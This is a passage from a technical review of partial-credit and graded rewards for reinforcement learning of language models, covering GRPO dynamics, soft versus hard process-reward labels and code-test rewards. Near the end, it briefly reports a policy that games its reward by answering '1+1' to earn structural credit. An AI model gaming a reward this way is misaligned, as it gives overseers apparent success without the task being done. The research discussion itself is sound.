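In this example, partial credit raises the starting variance of the scores from 0.19 to 0.82. But as the policy concentrates on the mediocre answer, nearly all its rollouts receive the same score and the variance disappears, as in the case of four near misses that all score 0.5. A strong signal at the start of training is therefore poor evidence that partial credit will help in the end.

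Their main theorem proves that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the right answer is rare enough, but under much narrower conditions than those in the simulation. For rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the policy must initially give the near miss at least 95% of the time and the right answer fewer than eight times in a million. If $p$ is the right answer's starting probability, training takes at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$ units of time with the middling reward, and at most on the order of $p^{-1}$ without it. The ratio of these bounds grows slowly as $p$ falls, and making the right answer a million times rarer multiplies it by only about 2.9. The true delay may well be longer than the bounds imply, so the simulations are better evidence of how serious the problem can be.

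The result also depends on how similar the answers are, because reinforcing one answer changes the logits of others that share its features. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre answer causes an even longer delay if its features point away from the right answer's, and in some cases the policy never reaches the right answer. If the two are similar enough, partial credit no longer causes the trap, and giving the mediocre answer a low reward can prevent the policy from learning the right one.

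This favors giving credit for shared working over giving credit for numerical closeness. A rollout that writes 17 × 24 = 408 but then gives 418 as its final answer shares most of its text with a correct solution, so reinforcing it probably makes the correct answer more likely too. A guess of 418 with no working shares little with a correct solution beyond two digits of the answer. This inference assumes a model with fixed features, but a real network's features change as it trains.

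### When partial credit helped and when it hurt

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on language models by adding two formatting or wording constraints to each of 4,000 prompts, such as requiring the response to start with a verb. All the prompts in a dataset had the same pair of constraints. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. They trained the main policy, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using 96 rollouts per prompt. A program computed the scores, so these experiments used graded scoring, as the partial-credit recipe does, but no learned reward model.

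When the policy initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, whereas the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. Two other small models, from the Llama and OLMo families, showed the same pattern.

However, the all-or-nothing reward was unreliable. In the main uneven case, the policy learned both constraints in roughly half of the runs and neither in the rest, while with partial credit it at least learned the easier one. Under the all-or-nothing reward, a policy that rarely satisfies both constraints learns only if it happens to sample enough successes, because of the zero-gradient problem. Even with the same random seed, small differences in the hardware's calculations could change the outcome.

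Some uneven pairs of constraints gave the opposite result. The policy learned both constraints quickly from partial credit, while the all-or-nothing reward failed, often because the policy almost never satisfied both at the start. The difference in starting probabilities is therefore not enough to predict which reward will work. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs for each model and published representative ones, so the results show that each outcome can occur but not how often.

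They suggest changing the reward during training, and cite earlier work in which a policy with almost no correct answers did better when it started with partial credit and later switched to right-or-wrong scores. Partial credit would give the policy differences in score to learn from early on, and the switch would later remove the reward for staying at a near miss. The timing of the switch matters, though. If the policy has already settled on near misses, every rollout in most groups will then score 0, and those groups will again produce zero gradient.

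### What a learned score changes

The best policy is guaranteed to answer correctly only if the correct answer, 417, scores strictly higher than every other answer. A learned score may not meet that condition, because a reward model trained with squared error predicts the average grade of answers it can't tell apart. If it gives 417 and 418 the same score, a policy that always answers 418 earns the same score as one that is always right. A small error could then put 418 ahead, which is the first of the two harmful errors in the table.

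Learned scores also differ slightly among answers that deserve the same grade. Four worthless rollouts might score 0.031, 0.028, 0.034 and 0.029. A checker would give them all 0 and leave the policy unchanged, but GRPO divides by their tiny standard deviation and turns the scores into 0.22, −1.09, 1.53 and −0.65. These updates are as large as those for a real near miss. Independent random errors would tend to cancel over many rollouts, but a reward model usually makes the same error each time it scores the same text, so training can keep reinforcing that error.

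The theorem is also less reassuring about rare answers when scores are learned. Its formal bound accounts for changes in the policy during training, and becomes exponentially stricter as training continues. With features of length 1 and a grading error of 1, the misgraded answers must have a combined starting probability below one in a million to keep the policy within 1% of its correct course for one unit of training time. At the learning rate in the simulations, one unit is only about ten steps. The theory also covers only a single problem, whereas a reward model may repeat an error on one kind of answer across thousands of problems, which together could affect many rollouts.

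Shang and colleagues tested learned scores on general chat prompts, using the output of a separate reward model as the true reward. They trained four policies with each of 13 reward models. One reward model ranked 82.8% of answer pairs correctly, better than seven of the others. Training OLMo-2-1B-SFT on its scores produced the largest improvement of all 13. Training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on its scores lowered the true reward by 1.95, while each of the other twelve raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. The reward models in this experiment weren't trained on partial-credit grades, but the result shows that you can't tell from a reward model's accuracy alone whether it is safe to train a particular policy on its scores.

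The team then changed the accuracy measure to ignore a wrong ranking if the worse answer scored below the policy's average, since training would seldom reinforce such an answer. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on the training prompts predicted improvement much better than accuracy on a standard public test did.

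Errors do less harm in potential-based rewards. These rewards don't change which policy is best, however inaccurate the potential function is, as long as endings have a potential of zero and the terms cancel. A developer could therefore use a learned score as the potential for unfinished solutions and let a checker decide the final reward. Errors in the learned score might still slow training. This method also still needs the answer key during training, and it gives no credit to a wrong final answer such as 418.

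## Experiments on training labels: graded against right-or-wrong

Most direct comparisons of graded and right-or-wrong labels also concern unfinished solutions. They use process reward models, which rate each step of a solution. The labels come from *completions*, which a policy generates by continuing the solution from a given step. The *soft label* for a step is the fraction of its completions that reach the right answer. The *hard label* is 1 if any completion reaches it and 0 otherwise.

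These experiments can show whether a soft label (a fraction) is a better training target than a 0 or a 1, but not whether a wrong answer should earn credit for being close, because both rules give the finished but wrong answer 418 a score of 0.

### Early results from sampled completions

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined both kinds of label and checked them against human judgement. They marked 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand, then had a 70-billion-parameter model write completions from each step. With four completions per step, the hard labels were 86% accurate. More completions made the hard labels less accurate but brought the soft labels closer to the human ones.

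In the running example, suppose a policy that has written "24 + 9 = 33" corrects the mistake and reaches 417 one time in ten. This wrong step gets a hard label of 1 if at least one completion succeeds. The chance of that is 34% with four completions, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. The soft label stays at about 0.1 and becomes more precise with more completions.

However, Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference between reward models trained on the better labels and those trained on hard labels, though they published no figures for this comparison. They suggested that the hard labels were already good enough. They used hard labels for their main experiments because an ordinary language model can learn them as two special tokens, without a new output layer.

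*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) reports a clearer result. Its method, OmegaPRM, uses binary search to find the first mistake in a wrong solution. It samples completions from the middle step, then searches the second half if any succeed and the first half otherwise. This produced over 1.5 million step labels. Training on such data with soft (graded) labels gave 70.1% accuracy on individual steps, compared with 64.2% for pairwise preferences between alternative next steps and 63.3% for hard (right-or-wrong) labels.

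The soft and hard versions used the same cross-entropy loss, so the difference comes from the labels, but the choice of data may have favored the soft ones. OmegaPRM concentrates on wrong solutions that begin well, and keeps returning to steps from which some completions succeed and others fail. In one published example, two successive steps have success rates of 0.25 and 0.5. Hard labels give both steps a 1, which discards the differences this search is good at finding. Accuracy on single steps doesn't show which reward model would choose better answers.

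### Labels between soft and hard

The two kinds of label are the ends of a continuous range, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, explored with one adjustable number, $\eta$. If $p$ is the share of completions that succeed, their label works out as

$$s_\eta = \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\left(1 - p + p\,e^{\eta}\right).$$

A small $\eta$ gives the soft label, and a very large $\eta$ gives the hard label. Values in between raise the label of any step from which success is possible.

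| Success rate $p$ | Soft label | $\eta = 2$ | $\eta = 10$ | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |

In practice, the formula is a way of grading optimistically. It comes from a theory of reinforcement learning in which a policy is penalised for moving too far from its starting point.

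The team used two 7-billion-parameter policies, one based on Mistral and one from DeepSeek. With each, they sampled 15 solutions to every training problem in GSM8K and MATH, a harder collection of competition problems, and 16 completions from each step. This gave about 1.5 million step labels per policy. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on each kind of label. In the main experiments, its score for a step was the probability of a "+" token after that step, not the output of a scalar head. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when the reward model picked one of 64 solutions. The outcome column is for a model trained only on whether the whole solution was right, and MATH500 is a 500-problem test set.

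| Policy, test and training method | Soft | Hard | In between | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, GSM8K, token | 88.9 | 89.1 | 89.5 | 88.1 |
| Mistral, MATH500, token | 39.7 | 40.1 | 41.3 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K, token | 89.6 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| DeepSeek, MATH500, token | 50.9 | 53.1 | 53.5 | 51.5 |
| Mistral, GSM8K, regression | 88.2 | 88.2 | 88.4 | – |
| Mistral, MATH500, regression | 34.2 | 36.4 | 36.8 | – |

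Most of the differences between soft and hard labels in the first four rows are too small to mean much, since 0.4 points on MATH500 is two problems. The exception is DeepSeek on MATH500, where hard labels led by 2.2 points and soft labels did slightly worse than labelling whole solutions. The intermediate labels came first in every row, but by small margins, and they had an adjustable setting, $\eta$, that the other two lacked. The team reports accuracy for different values of $\eta$ on the same two test sets, so some of the lead may come from choosing a value that happened to score well on them. The MATH500 score was 41.0% at $\eta = 1$, 37.4% at $\eta = 5$ and 40.2% at $\eta = 15$. There is no obvious reason for accuracy to fall and then recover as $\eta$ increases, so chance probably accounts for a few points.

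Hard labels also did better when Zhang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the policies on the solutions that each reward model rated highest. On the full MATH test, hard labels led by 31.5% to 30.4% for the Mistral policy and by 43.8% to 42.8% for the DeepSeek one. The researchers call the lead consistent, but soft labels were half a point ahead for DeepSeek on GSM8K. They argue that hard labels do well because a success rate estimated from a few completions is only approximate. With 16 completions, the standard error of a soft label can be as high as 0.125, and rounding every nonzero estimate up to 1 removes much of that variation.

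### Why direct regression did worse

The last two rows of the table matter more for the partial-credit recipe. They show results for the same backbone trained by regression to output a score directly. This lowered accuracy by at most about a point on GSM8K, but on MATH500 by 5.5 points with soft labels, 3.7 with hard labels and 4.5 with the intermediate ones.

The two methods also arranged the training data differently, so this result is not clear evidence against the recipe's loss. Token training put a whole solution into one sequence with a label after each step. The regression version split the solution into separate examples, each with the problem and the steps so far. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the split led to many more training updates, which made the model forget more of what it knew. They suggest the effect was worse for longer MATH solutions because these produced more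 examples, and that the model also learns better from steps in one continuous text.

All three explanations concern how the data was arranged. A scalar head can score every step of a solution in one pass, just as a "+" token can, because each step's last token has its own hidden state. The experiment therefore shows that this version of regression was worse, but not how much of the loss in accuracy came from regression itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also report repeated runs for token training but not for regression, although a gap of four or five points is hard to attribute to chance alone.

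### Before and after filtering

The strongest evidence against soft labels comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, whose design is also closer to the recipe. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) replaced the final layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with a two-layer scalar head that scores each step in place. They collected six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems and sampled eight completions from each step. They trained the soft-label model with squared error and the hard-label model with cross-entropy.

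For comparison, they trained a third model on PRM800K, a smaller dataset in which people had marked each step. In one test, the models picked the best of eight solutions to each problem in seven sets of mathematics problems. In the other, ProcessBench, they had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones.

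| Training labels | Best of eight, average % | ProcessBench, average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, from completions | 64.4 | 40.2 |
| Hard, from completions | 65.5 | 40.2 |
| Human | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| None (majority vote) | 66.2 | – |

Soft and hard labels worked equally well for finding mistakes. The soft-label model was worse at picking answers on five of the seven problem sets and level on the other two. No reward model beat the majority vote. Human labels gave far better results on ProcessBench, which suggests that the real weakness was using completions to judge steps at all.

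The Qwen team next tried to remove the bad labels. They had a 72-billion-parameter language model judge the steps as well, and kept a solution only if the model's judgment and the completions gave the same location for the first mistake. This cut a new set of 3 million examples to 1.5 million. Soft and hard labels gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels were substantially better afterward. The team concluded that noise in the unfiltered data had hidden the difference.

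### How label noise could reconcile the results

Soft and hard labels fail on different kinds of steps. The table shows four kinds, each with an assumed success rate and eight completions.

| Step | Average soft label | Chance that the hard label is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right step, easy problem | 0.9 | nearly 100% |
| Right step, hard problem | 0.3 | 94% |
| Wrong step that the policy sometimes repairs | 0.1 | 57% |
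| Wrong step that the policy never repairs | 0 | 0% |

Hard labels do badly on the third row, where they mark more than half of the wrong steps as right. Soft labels put all four rows in a sensible order, but they give equally correct steps scores of 0.9 and 0.3 because one problem is harder than the other. Which labels are better depends on how common each case is. Filtering changes that balance by removing most of the wrong hard labels in the third row, because a competent judge disagrees with them. The soft labels of 0.9 and 0.3 stay in the data.

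The filter's design may also favor hard labels. To compare the judge with the completions, the team needed a rule for using the completions to locate the first mistake. The natural rule is to choose the first step from which no completion succeeds, which is the first step with a hard label of 0. If the team used this rule, the filter kept solutions whose hard labels the judge had confirmed. No comparable check confirmed that a soft label of, say, 0.3 was an accurate success rate.

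This account fits three of the studies. Wang and colleagues had fairly accurate hard labels, at least on the GSM8K steps they checked by hand, so choosing between hard and soft labels made little difference. The Qwen team's filter favored hard labels. OmegaPRM used no such filter and gathered many steps with middling success rates, which favored soft labels. The account fits the study of intermediate labels less well. With sixteen unfiltered completions, a wrong step that the policy repairs one time in ten gets a hard label of 1 in 81% of cases, yet hard labels did at least as well as soft ones overall. Perhaps those policies, one of which solved only 29% of MATH problems unaided, seldom repaired their mistakes. Noise probably explains part of the disagreement, but the studies also differ in their backbones, losses and tests.

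A neglected difference between the studies is how they combine step scores into a score for the whole solution. The Qwen team multiplied them. Suppose a model trained on soft labels gives each step of a correct solution 0.9. A five-step solution then scores 0.59 and a ten-step one 0.35, although both are right. A model trained on clean hard labels would give every step nearly 1 and hardly penalise length. Multiplication also makes little sense for success rates, because the estimate at the last step already reflects all the earlier steps. Wang and colleagues instead took the lowest step score, which is less sensitive to length, as did Zhang, Wang and colleagues.

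### What a success rate measures

Part of the dispute is about what a process reward model is for. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers use the name for models that estimate eventual success and others for models that judge whether the current step is correct. The Qwen team wants the second kind and regards the first as a value function. For example, the step "17 × 24 = 408" is correct whether or not a particular policy then adds 9 correctly.

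Supporters of soft labels see the same property as an advantage. *MM-PRM* (2025), which trains a process reward model for mathematics problems with images, argues that a success rate also reflects how hard the problem is, how critical the step is and how uncertain the policy is. A hard cut-off would discard this information. The argument makes sense for guiding a policy through a search, where a correct step that rarely leads to the right answer is a poor choice. Problem difficulty is a distraction, however, when the goal is to find mistakes. On the olympiad part of ProcessBench, the Qwen team's soft-label model recognised only 29% of the fully correct solutions as correct, against 87% for the model trained on human labels. The hard-label model recognised only 28%, so rounding the success rates didn't help. When a problem is hard enough, all eight completions from a correct step can fail,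 which makes both the soft and hard labels 0.

*From Static to Dynamic* (2025) gives a different argument for soft labels. It trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on about 200,000 solutions, using cross-entropy with fractional targets, and argues that estimates near 0.5 are uncertain and pull less on the model. This is only partly right. The slope of that loss is the prediction minus the target, so a target of 0.5 has no pull on a model that predicts 0.5. But if the model predicts 0.95, a target of 0.5 pulls nine times as hard as a target of 1. An estimate near 0.5 can also be very precise, for example when it comes from a thousand completions, half of them right.

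Models can also learn success rates without fractional labels. *FreePRM* (2025) describes an earlier method, OVM, which uses squared error to predict the value of an unfinished solution from whether its final answer was right. A model trained with squared error learns the average of its labels, so with enough solutions passing through similar steps, it learns the success rate. Averaging eight completions beforehand reduces the variance of each label to an eighth but doesn't change its expected value. Soft labels of this kind therefore measure the same success rate as 0s and 1s, but more precisely. A near-miss grade of 0.6 for the answer 407 is different because it can't be recovered by averaging right-or-wrong labels, which are all 0 for that answer.

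### Better labels or finer labels

Cleaning right-or-wrong labels can matter as much as replacing them with fractions. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used a language model without access to the answer key to label the steps of 64,000 solutions. They made one set of labels from a single check of each solution and another from the majority verdict on each step across 16 checks. On 788 steps, the majority labels matched the researchers' own 89% of the time, compared with 76% for the single-check labels. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each set to write a verdict for every step. It scored 63.9 on ProcessBench with the single-check labels and 67.5 with the majority labels.

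Both sets of labels were right-or-wrong, so this gain came entirely from label accuracy. It required sixteen times as many checks. Those checks could also have supplied a graded label, such as 0.75 for a step that passes 12 of 16. That label would reflect confidence that the step is right and wouldn't depend on whether a policy can finish the problem. Rahman and colleagues used only the majority verdict, so they don't show whether training on the vote share would have produced a better model.

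Comparing two policies takes less compute. *Athena* (2025) keeps a step label only if completions from a weak model and a strong one agree on it. The two make different mistakes because a weak model often fails to reach the right answer even from a correct step, while a strong one more often recovers from a wrong one.

These methods are of little use for a dataset of synthetic sums, where a program can calculate that an answer of 407 is off by ten and grade it without sampling. The argument that soft labels fail because they are noisy therefore doesn't apply to near-miss grades, though they are still fully open to the objection that a fraction measures something other than correctness.

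### Graded targets on a scalar head

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, report the most favorable result for regression to graded targets. They began with the Qwen team's released 7-billion-parameter process reward model, froze its backbone, and trained a new two-layer scalar head by squared error. From each step they sampled five completions. The target for a step was

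$$V_t = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\left(r_t + \gamma^{\,n_m-t} z_m\right),$$

where $r_t$ is the original model's score for the step, $z_m$ is 1 if completion $m$ reached the right answer and 0 otherwise, $n_m$ is the number of steps in that solution, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Take a step that scores 0.9 and is four steps from the end in every completion, with three of the five right. Its target is 0.9 + 0.656 × 0.6, or 1.29, on a scale from 0 to 2.

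The new head was tested by *guided decoding*, in which a policy proposes several next steps and the reward model picks one, repeating until the solution is complete. On problems from MATH, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 68.5% without guidance, 76.3% with the original reward model and 79.9% with the new head. A discount of 0.95 also gave 79.9%. The new head used the same frozen hidden states as the old one, so those states must have contained information about eventual success that the original head didn't use.

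The 3.6-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of graded labels. The new head learned from fresh completions and final answers as well as the old scores, and nobody trained a comparison head on the same completions with 0s and 1s. In the experiments that varied the discount, the selection rule also combined the head's score with the policy's probability for each step, while ordinary guidance used only the reward model's score. The discount also gives more credit for nearer right answers, adding 0.73 to the target for one three steps away but 0.39 for one nine steps away. The head may therefore have learned to favor steps that lead to shorter solutions, which could help or hurt.

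Of the studies here, this one and the Qwen team's first experiment are the closest to the partial-credit recipe because they use a scalar head, squared error and fractional targets. Graded targets did better in one and hard labels did slightly better in the other, but both experiments changed something else along with the label.

### The comparison these studies leave untested

None of the experiments described above gives a finished wrong answer partial credit for being close. But one concern about soft labels also applies to near-miss grades. If right steps average 0.7 and wrong ones 0.1, the gap is smaller than between 1 and 0, so the model gains less by distinguishing them. Partial credit narrows the gap by design, and narrows it most for the wrong answers that are hardest to recognise.

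Suppose a model can't distinguish 417 from 407 and sees them equally often. With labels of 1 and 0, its best prediction for both is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25. With grades of 1 and 0.6, its best prediction is 0.8, and its squared error is 0.04. Learning to tell the two answers apart therefore reduces the error by only about a sixth as much with grades as with labels.

The same thing happens across the whole illustrative dataset, which has equal numbers of answers graded 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Suppose a model can separate right answers and slips of ten from the two worse kinds of answer, but can't distinguish the answers within each group. With graded labels, its error is 77% lower than that of a model that always predicts the average. With right-or-wrong labels, its error is only 33% lower, and almost all the remaining error comes from confusing right answers with slips of ten. Graded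 training could therefore look nearly finished before the model has learned the distinction that matters most for best-of-N.

Partial-credit scores may still be useful, because learning that 407 is better than 561 might build features, such as a rough estimate of the product, that later help the model find 417. Right-or-wrong labels don't directly train the model to rank one wrong answer above another. Experiments are needed to show whether this benefit outweighs the weaker training pressure at the top of the scale, and results from soft labels for unfinished solutions can't settle that.

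A developer could test this directly at little expense by labeling the same synthetic answers once with 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 and once with 1, 0, 0 and 0, then training the same backbone and scalar head on each set with squared error. The main measurement should be how often each model ranks the right answer above the slip of ten. Overall ranking accuracy would automatically favor the graded model, because only that model has learned an order for the wrong answers. A third set of grades, with the near miss at 0.2 instead of 0.6, would help show whether any harm comes from partial credit itself or from placing the near miss too close to the right answer.

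## Reinforcement learning with partial credit computed by a program

Developers can also skip the reward model and use a program's partial-credit scores directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. This separates the effect of the scores from the effect of a reward model's errors in learning them. If the exact scores make a policy worse, a reward model that reproduced them perfectly would probably do the same. Even if the exact scores help, a reward model's errors could cancel the benefit.

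This is a hard test of partial credit, because a program that can grade near misses can usually also check whether an answer is right. Partial credit therefore has to work better than an exact right-or-wrong score that is available with no extra effort. The experiments also don't show whether training on partial credit improves a reward model that only selects answers.

### Why the share of tests passed fell short

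Programming exercises suit partial-credit experiments because each has many tests, and a wrong program usually passes some of them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 competitive programming problems with an average of 104 tests each, sampling ten rollouts per problem. In the main experiments, a rollout could contain up to four programs, and the policy received the test results after each one.

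Under right-or-wrong scoring, all the programs in 60 to 70% of the groups got the same score, so those groups gave no gradient. Scoring each program by the share of tests it passed made such groups much rarer. But the policy trained this way did worse than the right-or-wrong baseline on three of five benchmarks.

The explanation that Wang and colleagues give starts from how unevenly difficulty is spread across tests. For 53% of the problems, more than nine-tenths of the tests were already easy before training, meaning that over 80% of the policy's programs passed them. Let $p_j$ be 1 if a program passes test $j$ and 0 if it fails, let $\rho_j$ be the share of programs in the group that pass it, and let $w_j$ be the test's weight. A program's reward minus the group average is then

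$$\sum_j w_j\,(p_j - \rho_j).$$

With equal weights of 1, passing an easy test that 95% of programs pass gains only 0.05, while failing it loses 0.95. Passing a hard test that 20% of programs pass gains 0.8. Suppose a problem has 100 of these easy tests and one hard test, and a program passes 90 easy tests and the hard one. The average program passes 95 easy tests, so this program loses 5 on the easy tests and gains 0.8 on the hard one, for a total of −4.2. Training therefore makes the program less probable, even though it passed the hard test, which most programs fail.

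Wang and colleagues attribute the inflated group average to easy tests, but the formula suggests a slightly different cause. A test that every program passes adds the same amount to every reward and cancels out. Easy tests therefore matter only when some programs fail them, and then they matter a great deal, because one small bug can make a program fail many of them at once.

Giving hard tests more weight is not enough to fix this. With weights of $e^{-2\rho_j}$, an easy test counts 0.150 and the hard one 0.670, and the program's total is still negative, at −0.21. The team's method, VeRPO, also divides each weight by a smoothed count of the tests with similar pass rates:

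$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha\rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j)+\delta}, \qquad \hat N(\rho_j)=\sum_k e^{-(\rho_j-\rho_k)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is 2, $\sigma$ sets how similar two pass rates must be to count together, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Together, the 100 easy tests now carry about as much weight as one easy test did before, and the program's total rises to +0.53. VeRPO adds this total to a second one, the right-or-wrong result for the whole test suite minus its group average. A correct result loses 5% of its value for each program the policy submits.

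The table shows the percentage of problems solved after training with each reward. The last column is the plain average of the other five.

| Reward | HumanEval Plus | BigCodeBench Full | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong, standard GRPO | 91.2 | 60.9 | 43.3 | 30.5 | 31.6 | 51.5 |
| Share of tests passed | 91.7 | 59.5 | 43.5 | 29.6 | 29.4 | 50.7 |
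| Weighted by difficulty | 91.5 | 59.8 | 41.6 | 30.3 | 35.2 | 51.7 |
| Weighted by difficulty and density | 92.3 | 62.1 | 45.2 | 31.1 | 37.6 | 53.7 |
| VeRPO's right-or-wrong part alone | 91.6 | 61.6 | 44.3 | 30.6 | 34.7 | 52.5 |
| The same plus share of tests passed | 92.1 | 61.2 | 44.3 | 32.0 | 35.8 | 53.1 |
| The same plus difficulty weights | 91.3 | 60.0 | 43.2 | 30.6 | 35.1 | 52.0 |
| The same plus both corrections (VeRPO) | 93.1 | 62.5 | 45.7 | 33.1 | 40.4 | 55.0 |

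Using only the share of tests passed as the reward beat standard GRPO by less than half a point on two benchmarks and scored up to 2.2 points lower on the other three. Difficulty weighting alone also scored lower than standard GRPO on three benchmarks. When the team added a right-or-wrong part to the reward, even the unweighted share beat standard GRPO on all five.

However, much of that last gain doesn't come from partial credit. VeRPO's right-or-wrong part alone averages a point more than standard GRPO, perhaps because it discounts late successes or doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Compared with the right-or-wrong part, which is a fairer baseline, the raw share adds 0.5 points on average, difficulty weighting subtracts 0.5, and the density-corrected reward adds 2.4, with a gain of 5.8 on Codeforces.

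Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs for these comparisons, so the half-point differences could easily be chance. The density-corrected reward's advantage is less likely to be chance, since it came first on every benchmark with and without the right-or-wrong part. VeRPO also beat standard GRPO by an average of 3.5 points with a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B. With the larger policy, its lead over GRPO across six benchmarks was 3.1 points when the policy had four attempts and 1.3 when it had one.

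The corrected grade no longer measures how close a program is to being right. In another example from the paper, one program passes 90 of 100 easy tests and none of ten hard ones, while a second passes 50 easy tests and five hard ones. Difficulty weighting gives the first program the higher score, 13.5 to 10.8, but the density-corrected reward gives the second the higher score, 0.41 to 0.13. The second program fails half the easy tests, which nearly every other program passes. Its high grade means its successes are rare and therefore worth reinforcing at this stage of training.

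A reward model could hardly learn such grades, because the weights depend on which tests the current policy fails, so the same program's grade changes as the policy improves. A model trained once on fixed grades could learn the unweighted share of tests passed, as Dong and colleagues' network did, but that reward had the lowest average here.

### Closeness in arithmetic

An arithmetic problem has no test suite, so partial credit has to come from the final answer or the working. Jha and Kumar gave partial credit for numerical closeness on the GSM8K word problems. Their method, CADENCE, is mainly *distillation*, in which a small student model learns from the probabilities that a larger teacher model gives to each token the student writes. They added a reward between 0.30 and 0.45 for a right answer and $0.10/(1+d)$ for a wrong number, where $d$ is the relative error.

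This reward sets how strongly training raises an answer's probability. Because the reward is never negative, this part of CADENCE, unlike GRPO, always reinforces a near miss, though weakly.

Jha and Kumar removed nine parts of the method one at a time. Removing the closeness term, which gives partial credit, lowered accuracy the most, from 69.8% to 66.3%. These figures are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7, for a student of 0.5 billion parameters and a teacher of 1.5 billion.

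The size of the effect is hard to explain, though. About 49% of the student's rollouts were right, and by the paper's count only 12% of the wrong ones earned noticeable partial credit, which raised the share of rollouts with a reward to about 55%. (The abstract gives the starting share as 38%, not 49%.) Each of the extra rollouts had a weight of at most 0.10, so together they supplied no more than about 4% of the total reward.

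The benefit also seems to depend on the other parts of the method. CADENCE beat a simpler version that used a right-or-wrong reward by 4.4 points with partial credit, but by only 0.9 points without it. Jha and Kumar conclude that the parts strengthen one another, which is possible but makes the result a poor guide to what partial credit for closeness would do in ordinary reinforcement learning.

The 12% figure is surprisingly low, because the paper counts a wrong answer as rewarded if $1/(1+d)$ is above 0.1. If the right answer is 417, every number between −3,336 and 4,170 qualifies. Most wrong rollouts therefore probably contained no readable number, perhaps because training cut them off after 192 tokens. If so, the student may have learned from this term to finish with a number as much as to get close to the right one. Testing a flat bonus for any number would separate the two explanations,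 but the ablations don't include one.

Two student projects from a Stanford reinforcement learning course allow a comparison between numerical closeness and another kind of near miss. Both trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their baseline reward was 1 for a correct expression, 0.1 for a well-formed but incorrect one, and 0 for anything else.

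One student gave extra credit for a value $v$ close to the target $t$. The other gave it for an expression close to a correct one:

$$0.1 + \frac{0.08}{1+|v-t|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1 + 0.5\,e^{-k/2}.$$

Here $k$ is roughly the number of operators and numbers that differ from the nearest correct expression. A program finds that expression by listing every solution. Take the numbers 44, 19 and 35 with a target of 98. The expression 35 + 19 − 44 equals 10, which is off by 88, so the first rule gives it 0.101. Changing one sign makes it correct, so the second rule gives it 0.403.

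| Project and reward | Solved in one try (%) | Solved within 16 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First project, baseline | 41.22 | 63.60 |
| First project, numerical closeness | 50.38 | 62.00 |
| Second project, baseline | 57.81 | 72.65 |
| Second project, edit distance | 54.00 | 77.42 |

The projects found opposite trade-offs. Rewarding numerical closeness raised single-try accuracy by nine points, but the policy's 16 attempts at a problem were nearly identical, so if one failed, the others usually failed too. They opened with the same line about getting close to the target. The policy trained on edit distance wrote more equations per attempt, and more of them were different. It also recovered from mistakes more often. Of its correct answers, 30% came after a wrong calculation, compared with 16% for the baseline.

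The size of the credit may explain part of the difference. Under numerical closeness, the best near miss is an expression that is off by one, which earns 0.14. A policy that is right 4% of the time and otherwise writes well-formed wrong expressions earns the same average from the baseline reward. Under the edit-distance rule, the best near miss earns 0.40, which such a policy would average from the baseline reward if it were right 34% of the time. The edit-distance rule therefore gives a weak policy a much stronger incentive to settle for near misses, as in the earlier example of two policies. This could explain the lower single-try accuracy under that rule.

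By the same reasoning, the nine-point gain in the first project is surprisingly large. Both students used an algorithm that subtracts the average score of the other rollouts but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a bonus of at most 0.04 stays small compared with the score of 1 for a right answer.

Much of either result could be due to chance, since each student ran training only once per reward. The projects also differed in the number of rollouts per problem and in how strongly they penalised the policy for moving away from its starting point. The second student tried four rates of decay for the edit-distance credit. All four lowered single-try accuracy, and only the one in the table beat the baseline on average across 1 to 16 tries.

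That comparison used 50 problems. On a separate set of 400, edit distance scored 28.1% in one try and the baseline scored 28.6%, but edit distance led by 3.75 points within 16 tries. The evidence is therefore somewhat stronger for edit distance's advantage over many tries than for its loss in one try.

The second project also shows how easily a policy can exploit partial credit. In an early version, the policy learned to answer "1+1", which is a valid expression and earned some credit for its structure. The student then restricted that credit to expressions that use exactly the given numbers.

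### When a policy learns only the easy part

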